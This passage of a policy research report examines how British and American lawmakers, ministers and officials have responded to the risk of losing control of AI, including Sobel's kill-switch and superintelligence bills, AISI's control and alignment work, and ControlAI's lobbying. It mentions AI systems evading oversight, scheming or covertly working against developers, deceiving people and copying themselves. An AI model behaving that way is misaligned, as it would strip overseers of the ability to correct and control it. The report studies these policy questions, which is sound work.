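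The government did not endorse the clause, NC12. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated it on 16 June 2026 together with 18 other new clauses. The debate opened with Liberal Democrat proposals on subjects including car manufacturing, election security and online fraud. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords, which suggests that NC12 was not added to the bill. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes him calling the proposed power a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system.

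### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban in Washington, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The bill would ban developing superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that such a system would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

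ControlAI wrote the draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* and says in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped. The bill defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses rather than by its intelligence. A system counts if it could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This is much closer to a definition of loss of control than anything in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, though it could also cover an AI weapon that was fully under a foreign general's control.

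The draft also restricts work that might lead to superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI system's ability to do four things with little or no human direction: hack, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money and develop dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The draft also bans work towards AI systems that carry out AI research largely by themselves. A company that let its models choose and run their own experiments could therefore commit an offence even if none of those models was close to superintelligent.

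Individuals who broke the main ban could go to prison for life, a harsher maximum than in Sanders's proposal. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and courts would normally order the offending models destroyed.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, meaning an MP introduced it as an individual and not on behalf of the government. Very few such bills become law. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, and backbenchers' bills compete for the rest. Introduction is also only the first of several stages a bill must pass in both Houses. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support Sobel's bill but were exploring narrower measures on national security risks. MPs often introduce such bills to raise awareness (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent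 AI published by campaign group*, 2026), so a bill that fails may still do what its sponsor wanted.

### The human rights inquiry

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House, took evidence on AI regulation in 2025 and 2026. On 17 December 2025 it heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school. The committee's *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) gives the transcript.

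Yampolskiy told the committee that no AI company had explained how it would control a superintelligent system. He said people could not predict what such a system would do, because the gap in intelligence between it and the cleverest people would be like the gap between humans and squirrels. He recommended that the government declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development. Mollick was more sceptical that anyone would build superintelligence, but he did not think his doubts were a reason to ignore people who were more worried. He was mostly concerned with jobs, education and mental health, and he wanted a body that could spot harms early and respond quickly.

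Six members attended. In his opening remarks, the chair, Lord Alton, raised the possibility that AI could supersede humans. He then called on the others in turn, which suggests they had shared out the main questions beforehand, so those questions are weak evidence of what each member believed. Some of the follow-up questions look more spontaneous. When Yampolskiy said that the best course was never to build superintelligence, Lord Murray asked, "How do you stop it being developed?"

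Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, had received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. He had read only the introduction and had never heard of the book's co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky. He asked the witnesses to rate their concern about superintelligence from one to ten. Yampolskiy said eleven, and Mollick said four or five. Swayne then asked, in a light tone, whether to stock up and build a bunker. Within six months he had co-sponsored NC12. The session may have influenced him, although ControlAI was also campaigning in Parliament at the time.

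According to a UK Parliament transcript, Sobel was among the questioners at another session of the inquiry. The witnesses included someone from LawZero, a nonprofit that works on making AI safe.

In September 2026, the committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. It had heard evidence about loss of control, but the call does not show whether it accepted Yampolskiy's argument. Members could want such a bill because of discrimination, surveillance or deepfakes, which are more familiar subjects for a human rights committee.

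The term "AI safety" can be just as ambiguous. On 10 December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second Commons debating chamber. One MP complained that the government had narrowed the AI Security Institute's work when it dropped "safety" from the name, and worried that the institute would neglect algorithmic bias, discrimination and freedom of expression (Hansard, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). According to the House of Lords Library, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, said in the same debate that the committee would hold the technology secretary to her commitment to legislate. An MP could support both points without having considered loss of control.

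### What these actions cost

A speech in the Lords carries little political risk and takes little effort, since peers do not face voters and the advisory limit in the January debates was four minutes. A speaker might look foolish, but that risk was smaller after the head of MI5 had raised the same danger.

Co-sponsoring an amendment is slightly riskier politically, because the MP has to back a specific power that the government has not accepted. That matters most for Labour MPs, who may want ministers to promote them. But MPs rebel only when they vote against their party's instructions, and the eleven could sign NC12 without promising to do that.

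Sobel has given up the most. He has put time and political capital into the cause, and told colleagues in his own governing party that their policy leaves the country exposed. He has also written that the threat from superintelligence "must be treated as a national security priority", which makes clear that he considers it a priority as well as believing in it. But hardly anyone expected his bill to pass, so he and his supporters did not have to answer for what a ban might do to investment or jobs in their constituencies. None of these proposals put MPs to the test that Ruth Calder, the hypothetical congresswoman, failed.

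### How much came from ControlAI

ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, worked with him on NC12 and backed Clement-Jones's amendment in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The peers who opened the two January debates also thanked the group, Fairfax for its support in preparing his speech and Hunt for "the support it is giving me". Foster and Baroness Ritchie credited it too, so four of the 20 speakers acknowledged its help.

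The real number may be higher, because some of the speeches use similar wording. On 8 January, Lord Goldsmith said he did not want the government "left scrambling for retroactive solutions". Three weeks later, Foster warned against being "caught scrambling with retroactive fixes". She also spoke of AI systems "compromising our national security and upending international stability", and NC12 uses almost the same words. The most likely explanation is that they were working from the same briefings.

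The human rights inquiry is the clearest exception among the activity described here. Nothing in the transcript of its December session connects that session with ControlAI, though Yampolskiy's recommendations were close to the group's own.

The members did more than repeat ControlAI's lines. Backbenchers have few staff, and outside groups often draft bills and amendments for them. But Fairfax said he had first spoken about the subject in his twenties, after reading *The Silicon Idol*, and Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. Some peers also brought ideas that were not ControlAI's. Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry like the Warnock committee of the 1980s, which recommended a 14-day limit on research on human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Hunt and Tarassenko both took up her suggestion in the second debate. ControlAI's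 briefings also do not explain why Markham accepted the danger but rejected the moratorium. Without ControlAI, though, there would probably have been fewer debates and no Sobel bill.

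## What have ministers and officials in the two governments said and done?

Ministers would not support Sobel's bill, but British governments have acknowledged since 2023 that people could lose control of AI. In November of that year the UK and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", as quoted by the House of Lords Library. Both governments have since funded work on the problem. By early December 2026 neither had a national law in force that limited AI developers because of this risk.

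### How British ministers and the head of MI5 worded the risk

Peter Kyle, then the UK technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that losing oversight and control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided "at all costs", according to the government's text of his remarks.

Kyle described how bad a loss of control would be without saying how likely it was. Taken literally, "at all costs" could justify halting AI development, but he had begun by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and a few sentences after using the phrase he assured his audience that government testing was "not a barrier to market access".

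In the same speech Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). He said its scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and how AI could undermine human control. Ten days later he explained the new name to Chi Onwurah in *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025). This time his examples of serious risks were all forms of misuse: weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

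Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, raised the subject on 16 October 2025 in his annual speech on threats to Britain, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. Most of the speech concerned terrorists and hostile states, but he also said that MI5 needed to prepare for "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He called this a potential future risk and said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", but added that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm. He did not attribute that last judgement to outside experts.

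A written parliamentary question repeated his phrase almost word for word in December 2025. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that unintended behaviour by AI systems could pose new risks, and that the possibility that this could lead to loss of control "is taken seriously by many experts and warrants close attention".

Narayan says on the government's behalf that AI may behave in unintended ways and that the possibility of losing control deserves attention. He says that "many experts" take that possibility seriously, but not whether the government agrees. Unlike Kyle, he does not say that losing control would be catastrophic.

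In another written answer on 5 March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan dropped the second half of the phrase and said only that many experts took the possibility seriously. The cut is weak evidence of a change in view, because officials often draft such answers from stock sentences, and in the same reply Narayan announced more money for research and said that AISI was now studying how inclined models are to take misaligned actions. It is more telling that he named no mechanism when asked how departments coordinate their preparations for a loss of control. One has existed since autumn 2023, when the government set up a Central AI Risk Function to coordinate work on AI risks with AISI.

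### What the AI Security Institute does about loss of control

The British government's spending is better evidence of its interest than its wording is. AISI grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. By October 2026 AISI had more than a hundred technical experts, according to Narayan's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026).

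Two of its teams work directly on loss of control. The control team looks for ways to stop an AI system from undermining the people in charge of it, even if its aims differ from theirs. For example, one AI system might monitor another as it writes software and flag anything suspicious for a person to check. The alignment team funds research on getting systems to do what people intend. It particularly seeks methods that need little human supervision, because people will not be able to check everything that more capable systems do.

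AISI also tests models for dangerous abilities. A minister told the Lords that it had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months, against "red lines" that included models copying themselves autonomously and deceiving people, as Westminster Brief records. When AISI published its first report on AI trends in December 2025, the government said the institute had seen early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. No model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in its tests, according to the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

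It is hard to say how much of this money goes to loss of control, because AISI also works on biological weapons, hacking and crime. The clearest figure is for the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, which Narayan put at up to £15 million in December 2025 and up to £27 million in March 2026, an 80 percent rise in under three months. A consortium provides the money, so the government's own share is presumably smaller.

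Funding research is also politically easy for a government, because no company has to change what it does. AISI cannot force a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Two months later *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the UK's defences, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and a "power to stop".

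Another of the ten was mandatory incident reporting. The government had already commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for loss-of-control incidents, and in July 2025 RAND recommended that governments consider requiring companies to report them. The committee still listed mandatory reporting as a gap sixteen months later.

### Why the UK has no frontier AI law

Before it came to power, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. In March 2025 a minister said that a public consultation would follow. By June, according to the Guardian, the government had dropped its short AI bill in favour of a broader one in the next parliamentary session. In December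 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one big bill.

In July 2026 a peer asked about AI legislation, and the minister mentioned in reply a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of AISI, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill.

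Ministers have given several reasons for holding back. The usual one is that AI has so many uses that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of systems at the point of use, as Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put it that January. For example, a medical regulator might check an AI tool that reads hospital scans, without anyone having to license the underlying model. This approach could work well for a faulty diagnosis but, like Sobel's kill switch, would probably miss a model that escaped during testing. The words "vast majority" leave room for an exception, which the manifesto had promised.

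Narayan also said in March 2026 that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". That standard is reasonable for most technologies but harder to apply to loss of control, because the most convincing evidence would be the accident the law was meant to prevent.

By October he was arguing that Britain could not solve the problem alone. He said at Imperial College London that no country can be "an isolated island" because developers distribute capable models openly. This is a better argument against relying only on British law than against having one, since a British law would reach at least one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

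In the same speech Narayan said Britain must build machines "that leave us, human beings, in charge". But when he listed what he had done about new harms, he named a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and a social media ban for under-16s. The government is therefore willing to fight technology companies over some harms. That fight was probably easier to justify because those harms had already happened to large numbers of people.

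Ministers may also disagree. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to settle how far rules should go and which risks they should address. If ministers do disagree, the lack of a bill is weak evidence that they disbelieve in loss of control, though it suggests that legislating against it has not been a priority.

### Andy Burnham's warning in November 2026

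Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, went much further than Narayan had in her written answers. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

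Burnham was acting on a letter that AISI's two directors had sent him, dated the day before he spoke, which he asked the institute to publish. In De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that they also wrote there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

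Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine, summarised the directors' reasoning. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. If it produces more code and runs more experiments than people can review, the companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems, and any errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. People could therefore start losing control of AI research even if it were not fully automated. The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data might slow this, and that many of their figures came from the developers' internal assessments.

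This is the British government's clearest statement of belief, though it reflects the uncertainty of the officials behind it. Burnham himself said there was a danger, but he took his estimate of what could happen from AISI. He also said that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

Burnham also made AI control a priority, saying it would be the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. He hopes the group will sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and had already given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. As recently as July, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026).

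Burnham also had AI misuse in mind. Days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The last of his four proposed "guardrails" is partly about keeping AI away from bad actors, while the first is that AI does what people want and that people can step in when it goes wrong. The £500 million in the recent Budget for testing frontier AI also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

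None of this yet binds AI developers. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluations. AISI plans to draft voluntary industry standards. The only bill Burnham named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend to include a kill switch. The government plans its own amendment to the bill, concerning a review of whether the bill's rules should cover government services. Burnham conceded that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

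### What the US executive has said and done

President Trump has been much more dismissive. In September 2026 he posted that the only control or guardrails AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press contrasted this with Burnham's position and noted that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority for national and economic security (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, WSOC-TV, 2026). His post is good evidence that he opposes new constraints, but it doesn't address whether an AI system could escape control.

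His administration treats the technical problem more seriously in its policy papers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House recommended that the Pentagon's research agency lead a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems. Its reason was largely practical, because unpredictable systems are difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. An official could therefore support that research without having thought about an AI takeover.

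The Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, was blunter in its January 2026 AI strategy. It judged that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". This is unusually good evidence of priority because the department ranked the danger of falling behind above the danger of its AI systems pursuing the wrong aims, without denying that they might. Officials probably had smaller failures in mind than a permanent loss of control, since the ranking would be hard to defend if they thought imperfect alignment could lead to one.

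The US counterpart to AISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. The comparison leaves out research that other American agencies fund, but the gap is still large given that the US has a far larger economy.

In September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord under which the companies would, in the Associated Press's phrase, "self-police". It may have had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its work, which it said fulfilled its commitments under the accord. One of the four, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to study loss of control directly, by examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions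 and whether anyone would notice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but pointed out that they gave the assessors less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September.

The US and China also agreed that September to hold a dialogue on AI. This is evidence of attention to AI in general, but not necessarily to loss of control, since the talks could cover only cyberattacks and military uses.

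Some of the pressure for a binding constraint now comes from AI companies. On 30 November, the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the US government to have authority to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* (2026).

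## What do advocates who brief lawmakers report?

Legislators speak more candidly in private meetings with advocates than ministers and officials do in public, and ControlAI has published unusually detailed accounts of such meetings. These accounts are good evidence that most UK parliamentarians had thought little about loss of control before anyone briefed them. They show less clearly how many came to believe in the risk, because ControlAI mainly measures its success in signatures, and people can sign its campaign statement for several reasons.

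### How a briefing works

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that she started in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. She first approached people who had shown an interest in AI, but that was slow, so she began writing to others too. When people didn't answer, she wrote again, and she reports that nobody got angry and some thanked her.

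A briefing takes about 45 minutes, and two ControlAI staff usually attend. García Martínez shows legislators the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and its list of signatories instead of opening with the claim that AI could cause human extinction, because a legislator who hears that from an unknown campaigner will immediately ask how. She says parliamentarians scan the page and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on it.

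Then she explains how people could lose control of AI. Like Malo Bourgon, she points out that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, so a system can deceive its users without being programmed to. She mentions experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and quotes Peter Kyle's Munich speech. She also brings polls and press cuttings, which parliamentarians often ask to keep. Much of this relies on authority, so some of the lawmakers it persuades may be trusting the experts without having followed the argument.

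Finally, the staff ask the parliamentarian to sign the campaign statement and suggest a colleague who might want a briefing. ControlAI hopes signatories will speak publicly and then act in Parliament, for example by backing amendment NC12.

### What parliamentarians knew and what they objected to

García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by mid-May 2025. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used ChatGPT now and then for simple tasks such as help with a speech. She doesn't mention a questionnaire, so this is presumably her impression, and it helps make the case for a group that exists to brief lawmakers. It is still plausible, because MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. When she posted the account on the forum LessWrong (leticiagarcia, 2025),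 one reader said civil servants had advised him to explain things to politicians as if to a 12-year-old, even to the junior minister responsible for the subject.

If she is right, many members who have never spoken about loss of control have probably never considered it, so their silence in Hansard is poor evidence that they reject the idea.

Some of those she met suspected technology executives of exaggerating AI's power to attract investment. García Martínez answers that scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio give the same warnings, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Others were unimpressed by the technology. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" The aide said this before the breach at Hugging Face, which would have made that view harder to defend.

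One parliamentarian assumed that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Others thought an AI system could scheme only if it were conscious or evil.

Some of the people who raised objections seem to have accepted the danger, but they doubted that governments could manage something as powerful as AI when they had not even been able to remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that another parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what he or she could do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." A legislator like this could believe in loss of control for years without any bill or vote reflecting it.

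García Martínez found that a parliamentarian's background, such as a degree in computer science or experience of writing regulation, mattered more than their party, although she had expected the parties to differ. She wrote on LessWrong in 2025 that loss of control was "not at the core" of the Labour government's narrative, which focused more on growth and public services.

### Why she trusts actions over polite words

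García Martínez gives little weight to compliments from parliamentarians, because they rarely tell visitors that a meeting wasted their time. She looks at whether they introduce her to a colleague, offer to sponsor an event in Parliament or, most importantly, sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of those she had met had signed, although aides and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would.

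This is a sensible test. Politeness may explain some signatures, but not all of them, because two-thirds of those García Martínez met evidently felt able to refuse or put off signing. It is harder to tell how long the conviction lasts. She warns that an argument can persuade someone in the moment and be "quickly forgotten". At least three signatories, Alex Sobel, John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne, also sponsored NC12.

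A LessWrong reader took a less flattering view of García Martínez's success, arguing that if campaigners could so easily frighten officials into acting, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should be able to get even more. Another reader replied that this would require parliamentarians to behave like ducklings, impressed by whoever reached them first. Both may be partly right. A first briefing on an unfamiliar subject probably has an outsized effect, and technology companies had already lobbied several of the people she met.

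### What a signature reveals

The text, in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, combines three claims:

- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.
- Superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
- The UK should keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The statement never mentions loss of control, and someone could agree with all of it without expecting people to lose control of AI. A signatory could accept that experts have said what the statement attributes to them and still think they are wrong. The sentence on security is about what superintelligence would do if it existed, so a signatory could agree with it while doubting that anyone will build it. The promise of regulation comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is backing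 her own party's policy, while an opposition MP might sign to embarrass the government for not delivering it.

The signatories seem to have different things in mind. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, has argued for prohibiting superintelligence. He wrote for the defence think tank RUSI that "We cannot expect to be fortunate with AI that is beyond our control" (Browne, 2026). Baroness Berger also warns of an existential threat, but when Ahmed (2026) asked about her aims for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, she said that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Baroness Browning also signed, but she did not say in the January debates whether she thought people could lose control of AI.

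ControlAI's staff also describe the same signatures differently. García Martínez says signatories acknowledged the concern that AI could cause human extinction, while Andrea Miotti, who posts as Andrea (2026), describes a coalition "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat".

We can infer even less from a lawmaker's absence from ControlAI's list. Lord Markham and Baroness Neville-Jones both took loss of control seriously in the January debates, but neither was on the list ControlAI had published by May 2026. Lord Alton and Swayne, who took part in the human rights inquiry, were both on it. ControlAI may therefore have had more influence on the inquiry than the transcript suggests, although both men may have signed after the December session.

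### One in two of those briefed, one in fourteen MPs

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It also reports that about 48.5 percent of the parliamentarians ControlAI met went on to sign. That rate excludes people who supported the campaign before their meeting and people who signed without one.

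Only about 7 percent of MPs had signed. ControlAI's list names 44 MPs and 44 peers, not counting a duplicate entry for Kim Johnson. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two Houses, so probably 46 or 47 of the 650 MPs had signed.

Both figures can be right because ControlAI had met fewer than one in ten MPs. García Martínez counts 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. MPs made up 42 percent of her sample, or between 53 and 59 MPs, depending on whether that share includes the staff-only meetings.

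Many parliamentarians must also have signed for reasons other than a briefing. If 48.5 percent of the 126 parliamentarians signed, that would account for about 61 signatures. Applying the same rate to all of the roughly 160 meetings ControlAI had held by May 2026 would give only 78. So about 47 to 64 of the 125 signatories, roughly 40 to 50 percent, did not need a briefing to persuade them. A few signed after emails from constituents, and others presumably followed colleagues. Dividing 125 by 160 would therefore badly inflate the success rate of briefings, to 78 percent.

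The share of briefed parliamentarians who signed may have risen from a third to a half because the pitch improved, or because signing became easier once 50 colleagues had done so. García Martínez reports that the campaign became much easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters. But parliamentarians she briefed in early 2025 may also have signed months later, and the two rates may not have been calculated the same way.

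If ControlAI briefed all 650 MPs and 48.5 percent of them signed, it would have 315 signatories. The real number would probably be much lower, because MPs who are most open to the message are more likely to accept a meeting. According to Miotti, the group started with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, so most MPs have probably been invited to meet and haven't accepted. García Martínez cautions that an unanswered email often means only that the recipient was busy. Even so, MPs being too busy to reply is some evidence of how much priority they give the issue, but not of what they believe about it.

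The 44 MPs on the list are also unrepresentative of the Commons. They include all four Green and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024, but only three MPs elected as Conservatives. Small parties outside government can support binding regulation without having to draft it.

### How many people ControlAI has met

ControlAI's totals look inconsistent because some count only the UK and others cover several countries.

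| Date | Total | What it appears to count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 70+ | UK parliamentarians, plus 8 staff-only meetings | García Martínez |
| January 2026 | 200+ | Parliamentarians in several countries | Andrea |
| February 2026 | 150+ | UK meetings, including follow-ups | García Martínez |
| March 2026 | 279 | Lawmakers in several countries | Andrea |
| May 2026 | 160+ | UK meetings | lgonza |
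| June 2026 | 300+ | Lawmakers in the US, UK, Canada and Germany | ControlAI |
| August 2026 | 400+ | Lawmakers in the same four countries | ControlAI |

The numbers are reasonably consistent. About 150 people in the UK and 50 in Canada and Germany would make 200 in January. By March, ControlAI had met more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany, which accounts for most of the increase to 279.

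The number of UK signatories has grown more slowly than García Martínez suggested when she wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The campaign passed 100 signatories in December 2025, about 13 months after systematic briefings began, an average of nearly eight a month. It then gained about 25 in the five months to May, or five a month, and in August ControlAI still gave the total as "over 125". Growth may have slowed simply because ControlAI turned to more ambitious requests. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, without success, to back Sobel's ban on superintelligence, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

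That letter is better evidence of commitment than the campaign statement, because its signatories backed a specific ban. If all 70 came from the 93 Westminster signatories, three in four of that group had moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban.

### How the campaign compares with others

To judge whether 125 signatures is impressive, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other UK campaigns. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They disclose a conflict of interest, since both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with ControlAI. They also let ControlAI comment on a draft, and much of their data on the group came from ControlAI itself.

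The table uses their figures for the campaigns that recruited national legislators. The last column shows the number of recruits per year for each staff member who worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Legislators recruited | Time taken | Recruits per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 17–29 |
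| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 8–33 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 1–2 |

The other two campaigns are hard to compare with these, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors (1,152 in two months) and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters.

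ControlAI does well, but its lead is less clear than the authors suggest. They write that its briefings produced more endorsements per staff member than Zero Hour's campaign. That is true only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 parliamentary staff, and they estimate it had between one and two. ControlAI's total also includes peers and devolved legislators, while all 87 of the People's Pledge's recruits were MPs. ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year. The authors count from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would cut ControlAI's overall rate from 94 a year to about 75.

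The paper argues that ControlAI had a harder task because its request was so new. The talk of extinction was new to most parliamentarians, but the governing party's manifesto already called for binding regulation. The paper also leaves out that Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, who are now on ControlAI's list, had already signed the 2023 statement, so the group did not have to convince everyone from scratch.

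The paper mostly compares ControlAI with successful campaigns, which is a demanding test and the best point in ControlAI's favour. It also notes that collecting signatures is not the same as changing policy. The Big Ask campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has not yet changed a law.

The same post counts AI companies' meetings with ministers. From October 2024 to December 2025, the industry had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. This imbalance may help explain why ministers stress growth, but the figures don't show what anyone discussed, and some of those companies warn about loss of control themselves. The comparison is also uneven, as the post acknowledges, because ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers.

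### What advocates report from Washington

ControlAI's American campaign is newer and smaller. According to lgonza, it had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff and in about nine months briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as aides in more than 90 offices. That is 3.4 percent of members and perhaps one office in six. ControlAI gives its US total as over 100 "members of Congress and staff", which could suggest that far more members attended than did.

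ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence, so it asks Americans for more than it first asked of UK parliamentarians. It publishes how many lawmakers support its campaign in the UK and in Canada, where it has more than 30, but not in the US, so the British conversion rate can't be compared with an American one. By September 2026 it had shared a draft bill with offices in both parties, as Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. This shows that the offices gave ControlAI some access, but not that they liked the bill.

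Advocates in Washington have found much the same ignorance that García Martínez found in London. She quotes one who writes as Mass_Driver and met with at least five congressional offices in December 2024. People in those offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A few months later, a member of the House did not know that people cannot readily interpret how large language models work, and the director of a district office asked for materials to help explain what a data centre is. Legislators who lack these basics can hardly have formed a considered view of loss of control. Mass_Driver also counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

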